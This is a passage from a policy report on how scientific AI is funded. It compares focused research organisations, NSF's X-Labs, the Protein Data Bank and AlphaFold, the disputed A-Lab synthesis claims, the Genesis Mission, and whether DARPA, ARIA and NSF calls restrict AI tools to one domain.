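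Cultivarium is the only one of these organisations whose best-known product is a trained predictor. E11 uses machine learning as one step in a longer process. The others have mostly built datasets, instruments and software that other people's AI could use. This fits Convergent's preference for foundational work and is probably a good use of the FRO form, but it means that FROs have produced little evidence about building domain-restricted AI models themselves.

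### Why the founders gave up fixed milestones

Convergent began by copying DARPA, with early proposals that set quantitative intermediate and final goals years ahead. Marblestone and Gamick now say this worked badly, because teams couldn't forecast the right milestones so far in advance and learned most from things that failed.

They replaced the fixed goals with several layers. The top layer is a "North Star", a clear statement of the final aim. Below it are specific intermediate goals that can change, then near-term goals that the team redraws several times a year. The team also has quarterly objectives, which can be as ordinary as hiring a laboratory manager. For PTI, the final aim might be cheap measurements on single cells, and an intermediate goal might be 27 samples at once. If a new labelling chemical failed, the team could drop that goal and try to make preparation cheaper without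 breaking a contract.

The founders kept go/no-go decisions, which they use to test whether a project's basic idea still holds. They say the result may justify abandoning the project early. This is close to what the theory recommends for a tool that outside progress could overtake. ARPA-E's managers also changed milestones often.

The founders' admission is more credible than most of what they report because it counts against a method they had chosen and promoted. But it omits how often teams missed the old milestones and whether the projects did better after the change. If a team can change its targets every few months, outsiders such as donors also can't easily tell a sensible change of direction from a relabelled failure.

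Convergent says it acts as "mission control" for its FROs. It sits on their boards, speaks to funders on their behalf, holds teams to their most critical milestones and helps replace executives. This gives it much better information than a donor has. But Convergent also chose the projects, and its own fundraising depends on their reputation, so it has a reason to delay closing one. A stronger arrangement would leave the decision to continue or close an FRO to a reviewer who has nothing to lose if it shuts.

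The founders had feared that good scientists would refuse jobs with neither academic tenure nor shares in a company, but they report recruiting department chairs and people who had helped to found corporate laboratories. They still struggle to fill some very highly paid jobs because they compete with large technology companies for candidates. This is likely to be a bigger problem for an FRO that trains AI models than for one that builds microscopes.

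Raising money in the middle of a project is also difficult, because a team that has found a promising new direction can't wait a year for donors to decide. Convergent now tries to raise as much as possible at the start. It also wants ways to begin with just enough money to find out whether a full FRO makes sense.

### Where the tools go afterwards

Convergent asks every FRO to plan early for what it will become when its project ends, whether a permanent foundation, a public body, a company or something in between. Each FRO also has a committee of experts to help get its tools into use. Several have found partners during their projects. [C]Worthy works with CarbonPlan, an established climate data nonprofit, to package and distribute its models, and Forest Neurotech saved months by using ultrasound chips made by Butterfly Network.

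In the autumn of 2025 Marblestone and Gamick wrote that the first wave of transitions had begun, but they named no focused research organisation (FRO) that had completed one. The two oldest, E11 and Cultivarium, reached five years in 2026. It is unclear whether they, or most of the others, have closed, continued or passed their tools to somebody else. The Lean FRO was still running in the autumn of 2026, with nearly two years of its original term left.

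Marblestone told MIT that people should judge FROs over about ten years, and by the companies, partnerships and larger initiatives that follow as well as by the tools. This is fair for a brain-mapping method whose main benefit might be a discovery in 2035. But donors could then judge the first FROs only in 2031, years after deciding whether to fund the next dozen. A simpler and much earlier test would be to check, a year after an FRO's money ends, whether outside laboratories still use its tools.

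He also told MIT that "no other entity could have released these tools", which is too strong. De Moura was already developing Lean without an FRO, and university laboratories release datasets and measurement methods every year. The defensible claim is that FROs built these things sooner or better, or made them freer to use. One could test it by following the strongest projects that Convergent considered but couldn't fund. If universities had built most of them within a few years, FROs would be less necessary than their founders believe.

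### Two British FROs

ARIA's residency led to Convergent's first FROs outside the United States, which launched in April 2026. ARIA's *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026) describes awards of £14m to Meridial and £7m to Echo Labs.

Meridial is building a microscope to follow the connections between neurons in living animals. Existing maps, including E11's, come from removed tissue, so they show a single moment. Imaging the same connections for weeks might show what a drug does to them. The project has a clear test, since the team can image the same connections twice and see whether it finds them again.

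Echo Labs is closer to scientific AI. It plans to collect large-scale measurements of ecosystems and train machine-learning models to forecast changes, as forecasters predict storms. These forecasts are harder to test than weather forecasts, which can be checked thousands of times a day, because a forecast that a wetland will collapse within ten years can be checked only once. Echo Labs could test its models sooner by predicting past changes from earlier records, if good enough records exist. Otherwise there would be little evidence for an early go/no-go decision.

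Echo Labs' award is well below the $20m minimum that Convergent originally looked for, so Echo Labs may need other donors or a smaller plan. Two of nearly 100 applications won awards, an acceptance rate of about 2%, which is less than half that of ARIA's AI Scientist call.

Bind Research, a third British FRO, models how small molecules interact with "disordered" proteins, which have no fixed shape and are therefore hard to target with drugs. It got its initial support from a different government scheme, the Research Ventures Catalyst.

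### The US government's version

The largest test of the idea may come from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which mostly funds university research through grants. In December 2025 it announced Tech Labs, a programme for full-time teams working outside universities and companies (NSF, 2025). According to *NSF to Issue Large, ‘Flexible’ Grants to Nontraditional Teams* (Zhang, 2025), the agency planned to pay each team $10m to $50m a year for at least four years.

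Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, had already proposed 25 independent "X-Labs" for AI in science in August 2025, and the White House's AI Action Plan had recommended long-term agreements with FROs. Adam Russell, who runs the NSF programme, said in *A New Model for Science Funding* (Ruiz, 2026) that he had followed the idea since the early discussions of FROs and was attracted by the chance to fund teams instead of projects.

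In May 2026 NSF renamed the programme X-Labs and announced $1.5bn for it over ten years. That is $150m a year, enough to support 15 labs at a time at $10m each, or three at $50m. The funding call divides each award into phases:

| Phase | Length | Money from NSF | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 12 months | Up to $1.5m | Plans the lab, its budget, governance and milestones |
| 1 | 24 to 36 months | Up to $50m a year | Builds the technology with full-time staff |
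| 2 | Variable | Decided at the time | Refines the technology or moves to other support |

A go/no-go decision separates each phase from the next. In Phase 1, NSF will make regular payments for reporting milestones to fund basic operations, and will pay much more in total for progress milestones, which require a quantitative result that NSF can verify. Teams may renegotiate milestones if the technology changes, and can reach Phase 2 without meeting every one.

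NSF's payment system is stricter than the one Convergent adopted after its own milestones failed. Suppose a lab costs $20m a year, and NSF pays $6m for reports and $14m for four equal progress milestones. If the lab misses one, it loses $3.5m, or 17.5% of its budget, and may have to dismiss staff. It could protect itself by proposing milestones it is sure to meet. NSF asks for high-risk milestones and expects good teams to miss some of them, but that may not reassure a team with salaries to pay.

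NSF requires labs to be more independent than most funders do. A lab originally had to be able to hire, spend, change its technical approach and control its inventions without asking a parent institution, and make decisions "in days not weeks". A university could host a team only during Phase 0. NSF later softened these conditions into an overall assessment, according to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*.

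An X-Lab is also meant to produce different things from an FRO. NSF wants results beyond papers and datasets, and platforms ready for private investors to scale up. EvE Bio's free dataset would not fit these aims well, and neither would Lean, which has many users but no obvious product to sell. Drug-design software that a company could license would fit better. The programme therefore offers less support for widely needed tools with few buyers than its resemblance to FROs suggests.

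NSF has chosen five topics so far:

- scientific instruments for sensing and imaging
- connections and light-based components for quantum computers
- AI for physical systems such as robots, which NSF has since retitled "Super Intelligence for Physical Systems"
- the link between a protein's sequence and its function
- computing that uses close to the physical minimum of energy

The protein topic is the most relevant to scientific AI. *NSF X-Labs Initiative*, CU Boulder's guide for its applicants, says suitable projects include models that predict how proteins interact with other molecules and new ways of collecting data to train them. Proposals are due in February 2027.

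No X-Lab has yet produced anything. NSF originally expected to choose teams in the first half of 2026, but its programme page still listed no awards by late November. The first Phase 0 projects were due to start in December 2026. If they last nine months and Phase 1 takes another two or three years, the first finished technology would arrive around the end of the decade.

Critics have focused on the unfinished rules. In July 2026, the month proposals for the quantum topic were due, NSF had not written the criteria for choosing which teams would advance to Phase 1. R&D World said the programme looked hastily put together, and reported that an NSF official couldn't say how much of a budget could go towards building laboratories. NSF says it left terms open on purpose so that each team could negotiate its own. This is reasonable for intellectual property, which varies by field, but less so for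 selection criteria, because teams can't plan nine months of work without knowing how they will be judged.

Watney, who supports the programme, argued that larger awards make it more important to choose the right team, and that NSF has to supervise the labs without taking back the freedom it promised. He also said that the programme isn't a true experiment unless it can fail, and suggested comparing it with a traditional set of grants. NSF could do this cheaply by tracking what the teams that narrowly miss out on Phase 1 achieve with ordinary funding. Convergent has never had enough projects for such a comparison, and with three to fifteen labs NSF may not either, unless it plans the comparison before making its first decisions.

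Cuts to NSF grants could also distort the comparison. The White House has proposed cutting NSF's budget by more than half, and NSF made about 8,800 new research grants in the 2025 financial year, down from 11,000 the year before, according to R&D World's *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund ‘generational breakthrough‘* (2026). X-Labs would take less than 2% of NSF's current $8.75bn budget, so it isn't the main reason for the decline. But if grants keep shrinking, the universities that train the labs' staff will have less money, and weak results from grant-funded researchers might reflect the cuts rather than the form of funding.

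## Comparison cases from grants and national laboratories

Nobody has yet run the comparison Watney asked for, in which similar teams work under different forms of funding. The nearest substitute is to take scientific AI built with long-running public support and ask whether a time-limited programme could have produced it. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from a public archive that is more than fifty years old. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes crystals, grew out of a database at a US national laboratory.

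### The Protein Data Bank

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The Protein Data Bank (PDB) is a free archive of shapes found by experiment. Before it existed, scientists posted each other boxes of punched cards or magnetic tapes, according to *The Protein Data Bank archive as an open data resource*. At a conference in June 1971, the crystallographer Walter Hamilton offered to host an archive at Brookhaven National Laboratory, and it started later that year with seven structures. Scientists already thought such data could help to predict a protein's shape from its chain, according to *The data universe of structural biology*, but it took almost fifty years for anyone to do this well.

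The archive grew slowly at first. By 1996, after 25 years of public funding, it had received fewer structures than the 9,250 that scientists deposited in 2011 alone, according to *The role of structural bioinformatics resources*. By 2024 it held more than 227,000. Deposits were initially voluntary, but journals and funders later made them a condition of publication, and more than 60,000 scientists have now contributed.

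The US government has funded the Protein Data Bank without a break since 1971, but through a series of fixed-term awards. In 1996, four government bodies gave Brookhaven National Laboratory another four years of funding to run it, according to NSF (1996). A consortium led from Rutgers University took over a few years later, so the funders could change who ran the archive without closing it. *Updated resources for exploring experimentally-determined PDB structures and Computed Structure Models* reports that NSF, NIH and the Department of Energy renewed the consortium's funding for five years in early 2024.

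Rutgers' *As the Protein Data Bank Thrives, Its Funding Is Renewed* gives the data bank's latest federal funding as $49.4m, or about $9.9m a year. The annual figure is roughly what ARPA-E spends on four average projects. The money pays only for the US operation, because European and Asian partners run their own centres. It covers expert staff who review each new structure, as well as storage.

### How AlphaFold learned from the archive

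AlphaFold is a neural network that DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, built with its own researchers and computers. Given a protein's chain of amino acids, it looks up related chains from other species for clues about the protein's shape. Suppose that position 20 on the chain has a positive charge in most species and position 90 has a negative one. If the charges are swapped in a few species, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein, because changing only one charge would have weakened the attraction between them. The network combines many such clues to predict where the atoms go.

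DeepMind trained AlphaFold to predict protein structures that were already in the PDB, adjusting the network to reduce the difference between each prediction and the experimental structure. Other public databases supplied the sequences of related proteins. Experimental structures also made a fair test possible. Every two years, the organisers of a contest called CASP ask teams to predict structures that laboratories have solved but not yet released, and AlphaFold won easily in 2020. DeepMind has since released more than 200 million predicted structures, nearly 900 for each experimental one in the PDB.

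The case is good evidence for long-term public funding of data, but it doesn't show that grants or national laboratories are good at building models. DeepMind's project had a clear test and took a few years, so it looks more like an ARPA programme or an FRO than a typical grant. Public funders could perhaps have paid a time-limited team to do the same work, but they could not have paid such a team to build the archive as well.

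### What five years could have bought

Rutgers estimated in 2019 that replicating the contents of the Protein Data Bank would cost about $15bn, or roughly $100,000 a structure. At that price, an FRO with $35m could pay for about 350 structures. DARPA's whole FY2026 budget would pay for about 48,000, a fifth of the present archive.

No funder had to provide $15bn at once for the structures in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), because thousands of laboratories did the experiments with grants to study particular proteins. The PDB is therefore a success for investigator grants combined with a permanent archive. A programme that ran from 1971 to 1976 would have produced few structures and ended decades before computers could train a network like AlphaFold. It would have failed if its final milestone had been accurate structure prediction.

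Time-limited projects did help later. Around 2000, several large projects set out to solve protein structures in bulk, and deposits rose much faster as a result. They didn't need to plan for the upkeep of their data because they could deposit it in the PDB, which already existed. A team that spent three years recording failed crystal syntheses would have no archive on that scale for its records.

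### The Materials Project and the A-Lab

The Materials Project at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory is an open database of known and predicted crystals. Its calculations estimate whether each crystal is stable, meaning that no mixture of other compounds made from the same atoms has a lower energy. Helix (2026), a science magazine at Northwestern University, reports that the database grows as researchers make predicted crystals, which gives machine-learning programs more data to train on. An international group led from Singapore used Materials Project data to find two new crystals in 2025.

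Berkeley researchers built the A-Lab to test such predictions faster. *AlabOS* (2024), a paper on the software that runs the lab, credits a Department of Energy research programme, Berkeley Lab's discretionary fund and the Materials Project. A discretionary fund lets managers fund an idea without waiting for a new national programme, so national laboratories need not always be as slow as Convergent suggests.

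Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe how the A-Lab works:

1. Researchers select predicted crystals that should be stable in air and for which they can easily get the ingredients.
2. A model trained on recipes from more than 24,000 papers suggests up to five sets of ingredients for each crystal, and another model suggests a temperature.
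3. Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them for four hours and grind up the product.
4. An X-ray machine scans the powder. Each crystal scatters X-rays in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged, so a neural network can compare the scan with calculated patterns and estimate what the powder contains.
5. If less than half of the powder is the target, a program uses the reactions seen so far to choose better ingredients.

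The last step worked well for a compound of calcium, iron, phosphorus and oxygen. The first four recipes melted into glass at 1,100°C. At 800°C they all produced the same two compounds, which had little tendency to react further. The program searched for ingredients that might avoid forming those two compounds. One new recipe formed a different intermediate compound, which left almost ten times as much energy to drive the final reaction. At 1,000°C, three-quarters of that recipe's product was the target compound.

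The 2023 paper claimed that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted (71%) in 17 days. Only 30% of the 353 recipes it tried produced their target. The other 250 or so are failures that one laboratory recorded in a consistent way, a small version of the record of failed syntheses that chemists lack. At the same pace of 21 experiments a day with no days off, the A-Lab would need about 13 years to record 100,000 experiments, so a three-year programme would need four or five such laboratories.

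### The dispute over new compounds

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the paper online soon after it appeared. He then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others to check all 43 claimed products, including two that had needed human help. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

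The main problem was disorder. A crystal that contains magnesium and nickel may hold them in a regular pattern, like the squares on a chessboard, or scatter them at random over the same positions. The Materials Project lists only regular patterns because random ones are hard to calculate. Even if chemists already knew the random version of a crystal, the database could list a regular version that nobody had made, and the A-Lab would treat it as a new target. The A-Lab could then make the known random version and report a discovery.

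Researchers can't always use X-rays to distinguish the ordered and random versions of a compound, particularly when its elements have similar numbers of electrons, as tin and antimony do. Five of the claimed compounds are related to the pigment Naples Yellow, and chemists described the random versions of all five in the 1980s.

Leeman and colleagues found at least one error in 35 of the 36 compounds that the paper classed as full successes. They found no evidence of the predicted ordering of atoms in 24 of them. In 18 cases the calculated X-ray pattern fitted the measurements very poorly, in 8 the team had changed the predicted structure to fit the data, and in 3 the compound was already in the standard catalogue.

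Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023, according to Chemistry World (2024). He supplied more data, which he said confirmed that the A-Lab had made the compounds. He accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

In January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published a formal correction, *Author Correction*, explaining that the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and outside reviewers checked the results. The reanalysis confirmed the platform's results for 36 of the remaining 40 compounds and was inconclusive for the other four. The success rate is now 36 out of 57, or 63%.

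The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The corrected paper counts a partly random version of a target as a success, so a relative of a known pigment can qualify. By that standard, the result is decent evidence that robots and software can plan and carry out syntheses, but not that they discovered anything. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review from November, reaches much the same conclusion.

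The weakness in the predictions also appears outside national laboratories. The same review cites Cheetham and Seshadri, who examined the crystals predicted by GNoME, a DeepMind system, and found little evidence that they were new, credible and useful all at once. DeepMind had also helped choose the A-Lab's targets. Juelsholt reported in a 2026 critique that MatterGen, a Microsoft model that generates crystal structures, had proposed compounds that were already in its training data.

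The dispute shows the risk of letting a laboratory judge whether it has met its own milestones. A programme manager who had asked the A-Lab to make 70% of the predicted crystals would have passed it at the end of 2023. The correction took another 26 months, by which time a three-year programme might have spent nearly all its money. A permanent laboratory is more likely to have the staff and data to reopen an old result, but university chemists elsewhere found the errors. An outside test like the red team in HACMS would probably have found them sooner. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) argues that policy tends to reward AI-driven productivity while underfunding this kind of checking.

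The A-Lab's failures were also useful to the Materials Project database. Three of the targets the lab couldn't make probably failed because the calculations were wrong, in one case because of a poor setting for ytterbium. The Materials Project can correct such errors for everyone who uses its data later, as long as someone still maintains the database.

### The Genesis Mission

The US national laboratories' main route to scientific AI is now the Genesis Mission, which the White House launched by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it, and Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, is its director. The mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). That would be hard to check, since counts of papers, patents and experiments would each give a different answer.

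The Genesis Mission is a US Department of Energy plan to build a single platform that connects the national laboratories' supercomputers, datasets and scientific instruments with AI systems. Jamison (2026) reports in *The Genesis Mission* that the project brings together all 17 of the department's national laboratories and draws on about 40,000 people, some of them from companies. Oak Ridge National Laboratory is adding two computers, Discovery and Lux. The industrial partners include Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and AMD.

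According to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5bn to the Genesis Mission. Companies have promised another $2.5bn, including computing and access to their models, so the real value of their contribution depends partly on how they price their own products. Gil said the mission still has too little money for its ambitions. The White House asked for $1.2bn for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in FY2027, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate draft would allow about $468m for Genesis work across three offices. Gil also disputes reports that his office is diverting other research money to the mission.

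The Department of Energy chose nearly 300 Genesis Mission projects in July 2026 and finished its first year of awards in October with a total of 297, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The October round included 12 larger "Phase II" awards, worth $159m in total according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026). That is about $13m each, five times the average ARPA-E award. Universities lead seven of the 12 projects, national laboratories lead four, and a fusion company leads one. The mission is therefore partly a grant programme for teams outside the laboratories.

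Some of the projects have aims that outsiders could measure. Fermilab wants to cut the time needed to design specialised chips from months to minutes. A team at Northeastern University wants to free hundreds of research hours a year with an automated assistant for a particle-physics machine. The University of California San Diego plans to make a database of RNA structures five times larger and train models on it, which is close to the PDB's approach but on a much shorter schedule. Like the protein projects of the early 2000s, it has the advantage of adding to an existing database.

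After a year, the mission's results were mostly preparations. It had unveiled its platform, attracted about 70 organisations to a consortium and made hundreds of datasets "AI-ready". Gil told FedScoop that making data AI-ready isn't the same as putting it online. A laboratory might have thirty years of furnace records on its website, but a model would learn little from them if some temperatures were in Celsius and others in kelvin, and nobody had noted which runs failed. Cleaning such data takes years and gets little press coverage. There is no sign yet of a discovery that the laboratories couldn't have made without the mission, but most of its projects were only a few months old.

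### How the forms compare

These cases are chosen successes, like the famous DARPA programmes. People remember the PDB's long funding partly because AlphaFold worked. A fairer study would list every scientific database that began in the 1990s and count how many are still in use and how many have helped train a useful model. The A-Lab became well known for a claim that its researchers later had to narrow, and Genesis is too new to count as a success or a failure.

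| | Continuity | Computing | Stopping | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein Data Bank | Fixed-term awards since 1971 | Enough to run an archive | Funders can decline to renew or can change the host | About $9.9m a year in the US |
| Berkeley Lab | Permanent institution with yearly budgets | Large machines within the laboratory system | Managers decide; no planned end | Permanent staff |
| Genesis Mission | Ten-year aim, yearly budgets | Public supercomputers and company donations | Congress can cut it; rules for single projects not established | Not established |
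| ARPA-style agency | About three years | Teams buy or borrow it | Quick, if the manager uses the power | Somebody else must take over |
| Focused research organisation | About five years | Donors pay for it | Founders and donors decide | A new home, company or foundation |

The clearest advantage of grants and national laboratories is continuity, and the study of Howard Hughes investigators also supports patient funding. But a permanent institution can still have uncertain funding. Genesis is meant to last a decade, yet in late 2026 it was waiting for Congress to agree its second-year budget. The PDB has three federal funders and foreign partners, so it depends less on any single decision.

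The laboratories' computers matter most for work that needs enormous numbers of physics calculations, such as the Materials Project's. They are less of an advantage for training large AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026), the speed that Gil wants will require access to the big technology companies' supercomputers. DeepMind trained AlphaFold without a national laboratory.

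ARPA-style agencies can stop work more easily. ARIA dropped its £18m strand after a conversation and a phone call, whereas nobody at Genesis could cancel a comparable share of the programme so easily. The practical difference may be smaller, since ARPA-E ended only about 6% of its completed projects early. Stopping quickly is also less useful for an archive than for a model. If a general-purpose model had overtaken AlphaFold in 2022, DeepMind's work would have lost much of its value, but the new model would probably still have needed the PDB's structures.

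Time-limited forms of organisation are weakest at maintaining what they build, and the FROs' founders had not yet named one that had finished handing over its tools. The PDB's funders avoided this problem by reviewing the archive every few years while expecting it to continue. A funder could do the same for the record of failed syntheses by paying a short-lived team to build it and a permanent institution to host it, and reconsidering the choice of host every five years.

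## Whether these funders keep the AI inside its domain

Teams write proposals to fit a funder's scoring criteria, so a funder that wants an AI tool confined to its subject has to ask for that in the funding call. Recent calls from DARPA, ARIA and NSF restrict the subject that teams work on, but almost never the model they use or its training data. In several places, the agencies ask for nearly the opposite of a restricted system.

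### What the calls allow

DARPA's expMath programme has a narrow subject but does not restrict the type of AI. According to DARPA's *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), it covers only pure mathematics, and a proposal gets no credit for uses elsewhere, such as verifying software. When an applicant asked whether any families of AI were off limits, DARPA replied that teams could use diverse ones. In its call for proposals, DARPA accepts any technical approach and suggests, among other options, letting a large language model call other programs.

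DARPA also complained in the call that the technology industry had neglected abstraction in favour of "purely statistical approaches". It wanted methods that went beyond language models, but teams could build on those models, and Lea's team used GPT-5.5 in its case study.

A newer programme, DARPA's *Mathematics of Boosting Agentic Communication (MATHBAC)* (2026), comes closer to a data restriction. It offers up to $2m a team, in a 16-month first phase, for mathematics that explains how groups of AI agents should communicate when they do science. DARPA confines the programme to scientific subjects for reasons other than safety. These subjects have a lot of organised knowledge and clear ways to check a result, and discoveries in them often combine several fields or start from an analogy.

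In one MATHBAC test, agents must rediscover a known scientific law after training only on literature from before its discovery. DARPA's examples include the Karplus equation, published in 1959, which relates the angle between chemical bonds to a signal that chemists measure with magnetic resonance. Applicants must also show that the training literature doesn't contain the law or deliberately hint at it. A general-purpose model would not qualify, because its training data includes textbooks that contain the equation.

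Read literally, this is a data restriction with an audit. However, DARPA wrote it to make the test fair, and it covers only one test in one half of the programme. It's unclear how strictly the evaluators will apply it, since DARPA expects teams to use agents that are already trained in this phase, and few of those have training data that ends in 1958.

Other parts of MATHBAC encourage systems that reach beyond one domain. Teams must name other sciences to which their approach could extend. DARPA suggests giving each agent a rough model of the agents it works with, "a sort of 'theory of mind'", and hopes the systems will understand how they themselves function. In the second phase, agents would rewrite their own code. The strictest sense of restriction rules out any model of people or of the system itself, so a successful MATHBAC system would probably fail to meet that standard. However, some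 teams must use small science models whose internal representations they can examine, and a tester would need the same access to look for a model of people.

MATHBAC is also poorly suited to funding ordinary specialised tools. DARPA (2026) told applicants that a proposal to apply existing AI techniques to a particular field, without new mathematics, would not fit the programme.

DARPA has been interested in broader systems for several years. Its *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery* describes building a subject's background knowledge into AI by hand as slow and as a limit on the system's creativity. For a crystal predictor, that knowledge might include the rule that positive and negative charges must balance. DARPA wanted an "autonomous scientist" that could work out such rules itself. The programme manager, Alvaro Velasquez, hoped to repeat the success of AI that writes code, according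 to Defense One's *DARPA seeks AI-powered ‘autonomous scientist’ to help researchers* (2023).

ARIA was more explicit about accepting broad systems. In ARIA's *AI Scientist Call* (2025), it told applicants that a system could be a layer on top of a model such as GPT-4 or Claude, and that covering many fields would not count as a weakness. It was looking for AI Scientists that work broadly across biology, chemistry and physical science. It let each proposal name a single research area because current systems are often specialised, as ARIA's *AI Scientist* explains.

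ARIA also wanted each system to write most of its own report, including what people did to help. To do this well, a system needs some way to distinguish its own work from a person's, which is a small step towards the self-model that the strictest sense of "domain-restricted" excludes. ARIA's licence covers the results but not the system, so it gives ARIA no control over what a team does with its AI Scientist afterwards.

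NSF's X-Labs solicitation has detailed rules about who may take part but none about which AI they may use. NSF bars organisations on a long list of government registers, but leaves the technical approach to each lab. For one topic, NSF's *Scientific Instrumentation for Sensing and Imaging* excludes software that isn't part of an instrument, so any AI funded under that topic has to be part of one. The same document excludes technologies with a narrow impact, so a predictor for one class of crystals might not qualify even if it were built into an instrument.

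NSF's protein topic comes closest to limiting later use. According to CU Boulder, teams have to assess whether their work could produce dangerous gain-of-function (changes that make an organism more harmful) and plan how to prevent it. NSF's topic on physical systems includes robots that adapt to the people around them, so some of those systems will need a model of human behaviour.

ARPA-E's DIFFERENTIATE program funded only work on energy design, and ARPA-H's CATALYST program funded only work on drug toxicity. It is not established whether either call limited models or data.

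| Call | Type of model | Training data | Abilities outside the subject | Later use | Strongest restriction required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| expMath (DARPA, 2025) | Any; language models suggested | Teams choose | No limit | Open-source licences encouraged | None |
| MATHBAC (DARPA, 2026) | AI agents; some models open to inspection | Older literature only, for one test | Teams name other sciences to extend to | Not established | Data, for one test |
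| AI Scientist (ARIA, 2025) | Any working system, including layers on commercial models | No limit | Breadth welcome | Left to the team | None |
| X-Labs (NSF, 2026) | No limit | No limit | No limit | Wide adoption; biosafety plan for the protein topic | None |
| DIFFERENTIATE (ARPA-E, 2019) | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| CATALYST (ARPA-H, 2024) | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

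### Four kinds of tool

A team can still build a restricted tool when nobody requires it, and some scientific tools are restricted simply because of how they work.

A proof checker such as Lean's kernel meets even the strictest condition. It applies fixed rules and learns nothing from data, so an inspector can read its code instead of searching a neural network for a model of people. Although its built-in knowledge is narrow, the same kernel can check proofs about both geometry and software. Many people wouldn't call it AI. The AI is usually the program that writes the proofs, and if that program is a general-purpose model, the combined system isn't restricted to a domain.

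A protein-structure predictor such as AlphaFold meets the data restriction because it learned from protein structures and sequences. The data still reflect some human influence, since laboratories study more proteins that matter to medicine than proteins from obscure microbes. This influence does not amount to a model of what people believe or want, which AlphaFold probably lacks, though it is unclear whether anyone has looked for one.

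Restricting a scientific AI to one domain doesn't make it harmless. Software limited to proteins might still help someone design a toxin, the sort of risk that NSF's biosafety plan addresses. Kumar and Garrabrant's case for restriction concerned systems that model people, and it doesn't cover dangers within the domain.

A synthesis planner such as ASKCOS also meets the data restriction, but the strict condition is harder to apply to it. Its network is trained on reactions that chemists chose to run, and learns from them to rank ways of taking a molecule apart. If chemists have long preferred a cheap and familiar reaction, the network will tend to rank it highly. In a weak sense the planner is a model of chemists' habits, although it does not model the reasons for them and is not trained to win chemists' approval. An inspector would have to decide in advance whether this kind of imitation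 breaks the strict condition.

An AI scientist built on a language model meets none of the three conditions. It is trained on human writing, which contains a great deal about how people think, argue and judge each other's work. Its output is hard to limit because it has to write hypotheses, code, instructions for laboratory staff and a final report. A funder could make it discuss only chemistry, but it would still have its knowledge of people. That knowledge matters most in this tool, because people judge a hypothesis partly by reading the argument for it.

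| Tool | Output restricted | Data restricted | No model of people or itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Yes | Learns from no data | Yes, from reading the code |
| Protein-structure predictor | Yes | Yes | Probably; not established |
| Synthesis planner | Yes | Yes | Depends on whether chemists' habits count |
| AI scientist on a language model | Hardly | No | No |

### What general-purpose models did in 2026

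The main pressure on restricted tools comes from outside the agencies. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes two results from early in the year by its competitor OpenAI. Anthropic also sells general-purpose models, so it has an interest in their reputation, but the paper is quite critical of both results.

One concerned gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. Physicists calculate amplitudes, which give the probability of each possible outcome when particles collide. They had long assumed that one class of gluon amplitudes was zero in the simplest approximation. A team showed that these amplitudes are not zero when the particles are in a special arrangement, and calculated them by hand for small numbers of gluons. The formulas grew much longer with each added gluon.

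GPT-5.2 Pro simplified those formulas, spotted a pattern and guessed a formula for any number of gluons. Similarly, a schoolchild might see that 1, 1 + 2 and 1 + 2 + 3 come to 1, 3 and 6, and guess that the numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2. A guess that fits the first few cases can still be wrong, so it needed a proof. Another version of GPT-5.2, with extra software around it, independently derived the same formula and proved it after about 12 hours. Analytical checks also showed that the formula satisfies a known relation between amplitudes and behaves as it must when one particle has very little energy.

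This is good evidence that a general-purpose model can contribute something new to physics. The physicists had already chosen the problem and knew where to look, partly from older work. The task also suited a language model because it involved finding structure in symbols. Anthropic considered it an open question how far the method would extend to less algebraic problems.

The other result came from First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not published. OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved six. But GPT-5.2 Pro had apparently solved some of the ten before the challenge came out, and at least one prompt included a hint about what kind of argument to try. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI conceded that the method left a lot to be desired. The result is therefore better evidence of what the model could do with some expert help.

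OpenAI's later batch of mathematics papers added to the pressure on specialised theorem provers, but specialised tools face less pressure where the evidence consists of unpublished measurements. In ARIA's simulated laboratories, models had no textbook to rely on and failed to find many of the hidden rules. Real laboratories are messier, which favours specialised tools whose builders hold unpublished data, such as records of failed syntheses.

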